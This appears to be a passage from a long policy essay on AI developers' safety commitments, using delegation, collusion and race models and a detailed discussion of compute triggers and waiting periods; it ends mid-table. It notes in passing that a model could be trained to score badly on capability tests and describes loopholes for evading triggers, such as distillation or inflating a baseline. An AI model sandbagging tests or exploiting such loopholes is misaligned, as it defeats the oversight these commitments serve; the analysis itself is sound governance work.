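Suppose a developer, Halden, announces that it will keep each new model out of internal use until certain safeguards are ready. Its managers expect that if a model is finished first, Halden will think it wasteful to leave something so expensive idle and will let its engineers use it. They therefore put their best people on other projects. The model is finished before the safeguards, and Halden lets its engineers use it while promising to finish the work soon. Halden was sincere when it made the commitment, but its freedom to reconsider removed the pressure that would have got the safeguards built. Rivals who expect Halden to shorten its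 wait also have no reason to hold back their own models in return.

A rule achieves nothing of this kind if nobody would behave differently because they expect Halden to wait. The first factor is then zero, and Halden may as well decide later. Anthropic's experience suggests that people do respond, at least to a standard within reach such as ASL-3. But staff who expect the company to abandon a rule behave much as they would without one.

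Kydland and Prescott found that a policymaker who is free to set policy each year produces more inflation than one bound to keep prices stable, without reducing unemployment. Similarly, if AI developers choose every release date freely, they could all move faster without any of them gaining a lead.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that it is "obvious when a policymaker deviates from the policy", and procedures that make changes slow except in emergencies. They suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after two years. Two years would be too long for a compute trigger, since Anthropic's fourfold multiple lasted less than two and a half years. The delay mainly needs to be long enough that a developer cannot change the rule for the model it is currently working on.

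### How much freedom to give a developer in a hurry

The policymaker Kydland and Prescott describe has the right goals but still makes bad decisions. A developer may also have slightly different goals from the public or its rivals, while knowing far more than they do about its own model. Deciding how much freedom to give the developer is then an example of what economists call the delegation problem. The version below follows Bengt Holmström's work.

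Let θ measure how early a model should be released, from 0 for the latest date that could ever be right to 1 for the earliest, with every value equally likely. The developer learns θ by examining the model, but the rule writer does not. The developer prefers an earliness of θ + b, so b measures how much too early it wants to release. The rule writer's loss is the squared difference between the actual earliness and θ, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

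With free judgement, the developer always goes too early by b, and the loss is b². With a fixed date, the rule writer does best by choosing the middle value, 0.5. The average squared distance from the middle is 1/12, or about 0.083, however hasty the developer is.

The rule writer can also let the developer choose the date, subject to a limit c on how early it may be. The developer then picks θ + b when that is below c, and c otherwise. For θ up to c − b, the limit has no effect, and these cases contribute b²(c − b) to the average loss. For higher θ, the developer goes at c, and the squared distance between θ and c contributes [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3. The derivative of the total with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b, where the loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

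| Developer's haste | Free judgement | Fixed date | Judgement with a limit on earliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| b = 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

Free judgement works better than a fixed date when the developer's haste, b, is below about 0.29, because the developer's knowledge improves the timing more than its haste worsens it. Above that, a fixed date works better than free judgement. A limit on how early the developer can release beats both until b reaches 0.5, where the limit has fallen to the middle value. From that point the developer always releases at the limit, so the rule is equivalent to a fixed date.

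A limit on earliness sets a minimum wait and gives the developer one-way discretion to wait longer. Suppose the right release date for a model can fall anywhere between day 50 and day 150 after training ends. At b = 0.2, Halden wants to release 20 days too early, and the best minimum wait is 70 days. If the right date is day 130, Halden releases on day 110, as it would without the rule. If the right date is day 80, Halden wants to release on day 60 but must wait until day 70, so it is 10 days early instead of 20. The rule can also delay a release too long, as when the right date is day 55 and Halden releases 15 days late.

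The minimum wait applies in the 40% of cases in which the right date falls before day 90. Right dates in those cases average day 70, so 70 days is the best minimum. A drafter can therefore set the minimum by taking the earliest date that could be right and adding the number of days by which the developer tends to release too early. Estimating that number is the hard part, because no log records it. The pull Karnofsky admitted feeling at Anthropic suggests it is above zero even among people who care about safety, but doesn't show how large it is.

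Holmström proved that a single range of permitted choices is the best arrangement under these assumptions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out more general conditions and found that a range is still best when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Their rule writer cannot pay or fine the developer according to the date it picks, so a regulator that could charge more for an earlier date would have another tool.

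If the developer's haste differs sharply between models, allowing only two release dates can also work better than allowing a range. If the developer has to spend money to learn the right date, the best rule can combine a minimum wait with a ban on dates close to the one the developer would have picked without investigating, because a developer that must choose clearly early or clearly late has more reason to run the tests first. These refinements are probably too delicate for a real commitment, but the last one shows that a minimum wait does not by itself make a developer use the time to examine the model.

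### When rivals can hold each other to a promise

The delegation model assumes obedience, but rival developers need a reason to obey. Suppose Halden and one competitor choose in each period whether to keep a promise of restraint. If both keep it, each gets 3. A company that secretly breaks it gets 5 in that period. If the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both get 1 in every later period. Otherwise, the agreement continues.

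A company that breaches its promise therefore gains 2 immediately but, if discovered, loses 2 in every later period. If the company gives each period d times the weight of the one before, the later losses add up to 2d/(1 − d). If p is the chance of detection, keeping the promise is worthwhile when p × 2d/(1 − d) is at least 2, so p must be at least (1 − d)/d.

At d = 0.8, discovery means a loss of 8, so a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter a breach. At d = 0.6 the loss is only 3, and the chance has to be 67%. At d = 0.5 detection has to be certain, and for anyone less patient even certain detection is not enough.

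The weight d depends on how long a company expects the contest to last, as well as on its patience. A company that expects recursive self-improvement to settle the contest within a year or two will care little about losing its rivals' cooperation after that. So the promise is hardest to sustain when people are likely to want it most. More frequent checks help because they shorten the period in which a company gains from a breach. If d is 0.6 from one year to the next, it is about 0.77 from one half-year to the next, and moving from yearly to half-yearly checks lowers the required chance of detection at each check from 67% to 29%.

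A fixed compute or time trigger raises p, since anyone who learns the operation count or the date can recognise a breach. Under a discretionary review, a company can break its promise and claim it was exercising judgement. Suppose Halden's board approves a model that it privately thinks is too dangerous. The competitor sees only that Halden went ahead, and it would have seen the same thing if the board had honestly found the model safe.

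This uncertainty also leads to false accusations. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a cartel whose members have agreed to limit their output to keep prices high but cannot see what the others produce. A low price may mean that somebody cheated, or only that demand was weak. The members have to respond to low prices anyway, since otherwise cheating would be safe, so price wars break out when demand falls even if every member has kept its word.

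To add the same danger to the two developers' calculation, let f be the chance in each period that a company that kept its promise appears to have broken it, and suppose the agreement collapses for good in that case too. The required chance of detection becomes (1 − d)/d + 2f, so each percentage point added to f raises it by two points. False accusations also make the promise worth less to those who keep it. At d = 0.8, lasting restraint is worth 15 and permanent rivalry 5. With a 5% chance of a false accusation in each period, restraint is worth 13.3, and the agreement has about a 40% chance of collapsing within ten periods even if nobody cheats.

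Suppose, using invented figures, that a compute trigger has a 50% chance of catching a breach and a 2% chance of a false accusation, while a review has 30% and 10%. At d = 0.8, the trigger needs only a 29% chance of detection, so it holds. The review needs 45%, so it fails, although 30% would have been enough without false accusations. Real percentages would depend on the wording of the commitment. A trigger based on effective compute would lose part of this advantage, because honest engineers can disagree about the estimate.

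Green and Porter's cartel resumes cooperating after a price war, and rival developers could also limit their retaliation. Suspending the agreement for three periods after a detected breach makes a mistaken accusation much less damaging, but it also weakens the punishment for cheating. At d = 0.8, the required chance of detection rises from 25% to 51%, even before allowing for mistakes. Rivals can therefore use milder punishments when breaches are easier to prove.

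### How rivalry and information change the risks developers take

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens if rivals have no agreement. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but teams can get ahead by choosing a lower safety level when μ is small.

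The teams also want different things. Enmity, written e, runs from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each unit of that chance is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, from the races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If that value is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the greatest risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses complete safety when its lead over the second team is at least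 e. Below that, its safety level falls in proportion to its lead.

At μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

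The comparisons are useful, but the percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. Every case is safer with less enmity. Adding teams increases the danger in every case in the table, though Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability.

According to the abstract of their report, the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their detailed results support a narrower claim. Complete ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is less than total and cutting corners gives a large advantage, as in the second and fourth rows of the table. When skill matters more, private knowledge tends to be safer. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42%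 if everything is public.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their own models, so they can choose whether to keep what they learn private or make it public. Publishing figures to prove compliance with a release commitment may also show rivals how close the race is, as Pachocki acknowledged of OpenAI's figures. With a hard trigger, an outside checker could confirm that a model is under a fourfold limit without publishing the count. A safety board would have to reveal more, because it must explain what the model can do if it wants others to believe its verdict.

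In the race model, a shared minimum level of safety could also reduce the risk. If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both had to keep s at 0.9 or above, the chance of disaster would fall from at least 50% to at most 10%. If both kept exactly to the minimum, the more capable team would still win, so it would lose nothing by agreeing. A common testing period is only a rough version of such a minimum, because s measures safety itself and a 60-day wait doesn't guarantee competent tests.

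### What the models leave out

This arithmetic assumes that the drafter chose the number well. In the delegation example, with b = 0.2, a 70-day minimum wait gives a loss of 0.029. If the drafter overestimates Halden's haste and sets the minimum at 90 days, the loss is 0.040, the same as under free judgement, and at 100 days it is 0.056. A minimum that is too short never does worse than having none. That would be a reason to err on the short side if releasing a model ten days early were no worse than releasing it ten days late, as squared error implies. But if an early release lets a model break into other companies' systems while a late one only loses sales, the drafter should choose a longer wait. A good number can also become a bad one as training methods change, and the calculation would not show this.

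The example also assumes that the two rivals face no competition from a developer outside their agreement. Suppose an outsider takes enough of the market to cut the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A company now gains 3 by breaching and loses only 1 per period once discovered, so the required chance of detection triples. At d = 0.8 it rises from 25% to 75%, and at d = 0.6 even certain detection is not enough. A clearer trigger does little about this, because companies that detect every breach may still gain more from breaching than from restraint. They would have to bring the outsider into the agreement or agree beforehand on what its progress allows them to do.

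The rule is also permanent in the models, but real developers rewrite theirs. If Halden may change the promise on the day it releases a model, it can get the 5 without breaking the promise, and better detection will not help its competitor. Advance notice removes most of the temptation. If Halden must announce the change one period ahead, the competitor can drop its own restraint when the change takes effect. Halden then gets 3 during the notice period and 1 afterwards, which is worse than keeping the promise however little it cares about the future. The notice must be long enough for the competitor to react and must also cover changes in definitions, since a company can loosen a fourfold limit by changing which operations it counts.

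### Which decisions suit a fixed trigger

The same company may need a fixed trigger for one decision and a board's judgement for another. A fixed trigger is preferable when the question recurs in the same form, when others rely on the company to keep its word, when the developer is strongly tempted to hurry, and when outsiders can check a figure more easily than a reason. It also requires a drafter who can choose a tolerable number and a company that cannot quickly change it. These conditions need not all hold to the same degree. For example, a strong temptation to hurry can justify a fairly crude number, because free judgement would be much worse.

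The date of the next full assessment best meets the conditions for a fixed rule. The decision recurs in the same form, outsiders can check the date against a calendar, and an unnecessary assessment wastes some staff time but does not keep a safe model off the market. The case for a fixed wait before a developer uses a new model to help build its successor is less clear, because the right length may vary a lot between models. But the developer benefits as soon as it starts using the model, and rivals cannot see what its engineers are doing, so a minimum wait that the developer can extend is safer than leaving the date open.

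A fixed number is a poor way to decide whether a model with strange test results is safe enough to use at all, because earlier models offer little guidance and nobody can say in advance which result should settle the question. Here a drafter has to rely on review and accept that rivals will find it harder to check. But review is only useful if its findings can change the decision. In the delegation model, a developer with b above 0.5 would release as early as permitted whatever it learned about the AI model, so a drafter who expects that much haste should give the decision to somebody else.

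## Setting a compute trigger

To write a compute trigger, a drafter must choose between raw and effective compute, say which operations count, pick a baseline model, and set the threshold as either an absolute number or a multiple of the baseline. The choice between raw and effective compute depends largely on when the commitment applies, because a developer can calculate raw compute from its plans before training starts but can measure effective compute only once it has a model to test.

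### The basic count

Engineers usually estimate the compute for pre-training a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations.

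Suppose the last model Halden fully assessed had 200 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fourfold trigger is then 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Halden would reach by doubling both the parameters and the tokens.

The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. If Halden's model had a trillion parameters in total, using that figure in the formula would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, five times too high. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticized policies for not specifying how to treat these models, and recommended counting the operations for all the experts. Multiplying the active parameters by all the tokens does this, because it counts each expert for the tokens it processed.

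The hardware gives a second estimate. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, Halden would have needed about 20,000 of them for 16 weeks. An auditor could compare that figure with Halden's records. The two estimates won't match exactly, partly because engineers often repeat calculations to save memory, so the commitment should name one method as the official count.

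Heim and Koessler thought the exact method was not critical, since the compute used for large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a legal threshold meant to separate models that differ tenfold in compute. But with a fourfold trigger, a twofold error could easily determine whether the developer has to act.

### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and discarded runs

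Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that recounting for each version would be a burden. They also pointed out that the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training.

This advice is out of date. From about September 2024, developers began using far more compute for reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this stage, which follows pre-training, tenfold every four months. At that rate it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI doubted that such growth could continue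 for much more than a year, but after eight months a count of pre-training alone could already miss half the total.

The formula needs a small change for reinforcement learning. The model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which takes about six more. Generating synthetic data with another model also takes about two operations per token for each of that model's active parameters.

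Suppose Halden trains a new model with the same pre-training compute as the old one, then has it write 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learn from them all. The pre-training data includes 4 trillion tokens written by a larger model, which had a trillion active parameters and had learned from 20 trillion tokens. If the old model used almost none of these methods, its compute count stays at 2.4 × 10²⁵, but the new model's count depends heavily on how training compute is defined.

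| What Halden counts | Total FLOP | Multiple of the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |
| Also reinforcement learning | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 |
| Also writing the synthetic data | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 |
| Also training the larger model that wrote the data | 1.68 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 |

A fourfold trigger fires only under the last definition. A recital in the EU AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so it covers at least the third row. It doesn't specify whether to add the training of the larger model, and Epoch AI raises the same question without answering it.

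A good reason to include the larger model's training compute is that a distilled model can acquire much of the larger model's ability with very little additional compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If Halden could ignore the larger model's training, it could build a huge model, keep it in the laboratory and deploy a distilled copy without triggering an assessment.

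But counting the larger model's training compute every time would force Halden to fully assess every small model it distils, even when it had already fully assessed the larger one. A sensible compromise is to count that compute only if the larger model has not had a full assessment. If another company built the larger model, Halden may not know how much compute was used to train it, so the commitment should specify whose estimate Halden will use.

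Discarded runs are easier to deal with. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments, going by press accounts. If Halden counted all its experiments, the trigger would measure the size of its research budget. If engineers abandon a run and start again from nothing, the abandoned operations did not contribute to the new model and need not count. If they restart from a saved copy, everything up to that copy should count. A drafter could put all this into a definition such as this one:

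> Training compute means every operation that shaped the model's final parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and every operation used to generate its training data. If another model supplied training data and has not had a full assessment, the compute used to train that model also counts. Runs that contributed neither parameters nor data do not count.

Under this definition, a company that continues training someone else's published model has to count the compute used in the original training. Hooker warns that such totals will become harder to establish as developers pass models to one another between stages. She also asks how to count compute when a developer averages the parameters of several models. The definition includes the compute used to train all of them, since they all shaped the result.

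### Choosing the baseline

Because the trigger counts from the last model Halden fully assessed, Halden cannot avoid it through a series of small increases. But the trigger can miss a much stronger model if the last assessed model used a lot of compute and performed poorly. Suppose Halden fully assesses a disappointing model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which raises the next trigger to 3.84 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Halden uses much better data six months later to train a far stronger model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the trigger does not fire.

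To prevent this, the baseline could be the lowest training compute of any flagship model that Halden fully assessed in the past year. Here the baseline would still be 2.4 × 10²⁵, and the stronger model would have used more than four times as much. Halden would have to do some unnecessary assessments, but it could no longer raise its own limit by training a large, poor model. It should also recalculate the baseline whenever it changes the definition of training compute, so that old and new models are measured the same way.

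### How to estimate effective compute

To estimate a new model's effective compute, Halden could use its old method to train several small models of different sizes, plot their performance against compute, and extend the line to the new model's performance. Suppose the line reaches that performance at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the new model took only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The new method is then four times as efficient as the old one. Halden has increased raw compute by only a quarter over the baseline of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it has increased effective compute fivefold, so only a trigger based on effective compute is met.

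The result depends on how Halden measures performance. Test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, changes smoothly with compute but is a poor guide to dangerous abilities. Scores on practical tests are more relevant, but they can jump, and a company could train a model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler thought companies could use effective compute internally, but for these reasons they advised regulators not to rely on it.

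Outside researchers can estimate how quickly methods are improving across the industry. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's openly released models, because each generation used one method throughout. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

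This estimate had a range of 1x to 50x. Most of the uncertainty came from k, which differed between the generations. The first generation gave about 5x a year, the second 4x and Llama 3.1 about 20x. Ho and colleagues doubted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9x.

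The same uncertainty can decide whether a particular model meets a trigger. On Ho and colleagues' scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That difference equals a 4.4-fold increase in effective compute with the average value of k, a 3.5-fold increase with the value from Llama 2, and an eightfold increase with the value from Llama 3.1. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about whether the model met the fourfold trigger that Anthropic had at the time. Anthropic had its own tests for applying the trigger, so these estimates do not establish whether it met its obligations.

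Another difficulty is that a better method may help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that measured the gain only in small experiments could therefore badly underestimate it for a frontier model. But these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating the trend by five orders of magnitude.

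*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual model, which multiplies compute by a single efficiency factor, is wrong for this reason. A commitment that uses effective compute should at least require the company to measure the efficiency gain at several sizes and account for any increase with scale.

### How often a fourfold trigger fires

If raw compute grows *g*-fold and methods become *a* times as efficient each year, effective compute reaches a fourfold trigger after 12 × ln 4 / ln(*g* × *a*) months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts *g* at about 5 for the models that use the most compute.

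| Yearly gain in efficiency | Months until a fourfold increase |
|---|---|
| Not counted (raw compute) | 10 |
| 3x | 6 |
| 6x | 5 |
| 10x | 4 |
| 50x | 3 |

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose estimate many researchers still use. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which includes it among four estimates, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x.

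Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Its writer accepts that one of his earlier papers may have overstated the growth rate by as much as nine times because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability fell between 2023 and 2025, and found 16x to 60x a year depending on how it combined the data. It forecast about 20x for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) still gave the range as 3x to 60x.

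The disagreement matters less for setting the multiple than these ranges suggest. The estimates range from 3x to 50x a year, a factor of almost 17, but the expected time between assessments only falls from six months to three. The drafter can choose a multiple that gives a tolerable interval across the whole range, then use measurements of each model to determine when the trigger fires.

If Halden wants to avoid those measurements, it could use a lower multiple of raw compute. If raw compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 6x, a twofold raw-compute trigger fires about as often as a fourfold effective-compute trigger. But if Halden improves its methods without increasing compute, the raw-compute trigger never fires.

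Halden could also fix the efficiency rate in the commitment and multiply the raw ratio by 6 for each year since it trained the baseline model. A model with twice the compute, trained six months later, would count as a 4.9-fold increase and set off an assessment. Anyone with the two compute figures and the two dates could check this. The trigger would also fire after about nine months if raw compute stayed flat, but would still miss a sudden breakthrough in efficiency.

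### Whether compute tracks capability

GPT-5 is the clearest recent case of a stronger model that probably took less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that this trend would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year.

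Epoch AI explains this mainly by new reasoning techniques, which could reduce the pre-training needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and it was under competitive pressure to release something soon. These are outside estimates, since OpenAI did not publish its compute counts.

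GPT-5 would not have set off a raw compute trigger at any multiple above 1x of GPT-4.5, but it almost certainly would have set off an effective compute trigger. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5, which equals a 28-fold increase in effective compute with the average k and at least a 16-fold increase with all three values of k. Some of that gain came from letting GPT-5 reason at length when it answered, rather than from training. Effective compute is still precise enough to detect a jump this large, though not to settle a case like Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

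GPT-5 was not the only exception. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. A trigger fixed permanently at four times GPT-4's raw compute would have missed them, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Conversely, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. Epoch AI expected compute to start growing again and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

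Compute tracks capability much better over longer periods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that an almost 5,000-fold increase in training compute explained most of the progress at the frontier. Improvements shared across the industry multiplied efficiency by only 7.5 over the same period. But developers' own techniques changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. If an ordinary developer needed 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a dangerous capability, the most efficient developer could in principle reach it with 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

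These findings are consistent because a 5,000-fold increase in compute outweighs differences in technique, but a fourfold increase between one model and the next often does not. The gaps between companies are also a reason to compare each company's models with its own earlier ones. This doesn't remove the problem, because the same study found large variation among models from a single developer.

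Developers can also improve a model's results after training by giving it more compute when it answers, so that it can reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. The effect has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might make little use of 100,000 times as much compute per answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that some abilities that take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length and samples many answers. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be well below both the European and Californian legal thresholds.

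Adding this compute to the training count would not work well, because the total would depend on how people used the model. A developer can more easily limit the compute per task that its last assessment covers. If Halden tested a model with up to an hour of computing per task, it could promise a new assessment before its own engineers gave the model more than ten hours. Such a limit is particularly useful for internal deployment, where the company controls how much compute each task gets and can use far more than a typical customer.

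### Heim and Koessler's filter and Hooker's objections

In the best-known argument about compute thresholds, in 2024, Hooker called the existing ones shortsighted and likely to fail, while Heim and Koessler defended them. But neither side thinks compute alone should decide what a developer must do to make a model safe.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute rises roughly with capability and is easy to calculate. A developer knows it before training and cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. Outsiders can check it without seeing how the model works. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Regulators would then use tests of each model's abilities to decide which safeguards it needs.

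They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with test loss, test loss with capability, and capability with risk. They also accept that regulators will have to keep changing the threshold and that compute could eventually stop being useful for this purpose.

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to justify any fixed threshold. Researchers can predict test loss from compute fairly well, but they can't predict when a specific ability will appear, and they often fit their predictions to fewer than 100 models. She found no published justification for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The United States had also set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also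 avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She shows small models overtaking large ones on a public leaderboard, but measures size in parameters. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes more compute than training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The small model's success in such a case is evidence against a parameter threshold, but little evidence about a compute threshold.

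Hooker accepts that operation counts allow fair comparisons between different kinds of hardware, that cloud providers might be able to infer them, and that larger models make some risks worse, such as leaking memorised private data. She would keep compute as one part of a broader risk index, and use the index to select roughly the top 5 to 10% of models each year for scrutiny.

Events since 2024 have supported her view on one important point. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but reasoning models weakened it within months. They had partly allowed for this by estimating that improvements after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute and suggesting that regulators might leave a tenfold margin. A regulator that followed this advice would have been reasonably well prepared, but a company with a fourfold trigger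 would not, because a tenfold improvement in method could take a model well past the point at which it should have been reassessed.

But Hooker's alternative works poorly for a single company's commitment. A developer that releases three major models a year has no meaningful top 10%. If it ranked its models against the whole industry, it would need its rivals' figures, and it could not know the result before training. A percentile also selects the same share of models no matter how dangerous they all become.

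*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using test results to recalibrate the compute threshold over time. It keeps compute as the trigger because no set of tests covers dangers that nobody has thought of. Halden could do the same on a small scale. If a full assessment found that a model had gained much more ability than expected from its compute, the company would have to lower the multiple for the next assessment.

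Used this way, compute only determines when someone must look closely at a model, as in Heim and Koessler's filter. Hooker's main objection still applies, because nobody looks closely at a dangerous model that stays under the threshold, so a developer should not use raw compute as its only trigger.

### Absolute thresholds in law and relative ones in commitments

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Halden's baseline model exceeds the European threshold, and Halden's fourfold trigger of 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is just below California's.

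An absolute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As companies use more compute, it covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Better methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

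These changes call for opposite corrections. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to lower a threshold as dangerous models became cheaper to train. Heim and Koessler agree that this can be necessary, but point out that a lower threshold also covers more start-ups and universities, which may be a reason to raise it. A law with an absolute threshold can allow for corrections, as the EU does by letting the Commission amend its threshold, but someone still has to decide whether it is worse to miss dangerous models or to cover small developers.

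A trigger set as a multiple of an earlier model's compute goes out of date more slowly than a fixed one because the baseline moves with the developer's models. It also helps the developer decide which new models need more scrutiny than the last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that lawmakers use thresholds to decide who has to comply and to spare smaller companies. If all of a leading developer's new models exceed 10²⁶ operations, as they may, the legal threshold no longer helps it decide which ones need more scrutiny.

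| Trigger | Who can calculate it before training | How it becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute number, raw compute | The developer, from its plans | It covers ever more models, and misses efficient ones |
| Multiple of raw compute | The developer, if it knows the baseline count | It fires too rarely if progress comes from better methods |
| Multiple of effective compute | Nobody, though the developer can make a forecast | It lasts longer, but the tests behind it need replacing |

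A commitment about the start of training therefore has to use planned raw compute. The developer should also count operations during the run, since it may add data or extend reinforcement learning. If the run passes the trigger unexpectedly, the developer should take the promised action from that moment. For internal deployment or public release, the developer can use effective compute as well, because by then it has a model to test.

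If an agreement or law used only multiples, a new company's first model could be as large as anyone's without triggering an assessment, because the company would have no baseline. An absolute threshold can cover that first model, and the multiple can apply to later ones.

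## Setting a waiting period or review interval

A time limit does not depend on an accurate count of a model's operations, so it can catch models that a compute trigger misses. The drafter has to state which event starts the period, what the developer may not do until it ends, and how many days it lasts. The right length depends on the danger, and a time limit can take four forms that address different dangers.

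### Four kinds of time limit

| Time limit | How Halden might write it | Main risk it reduces |
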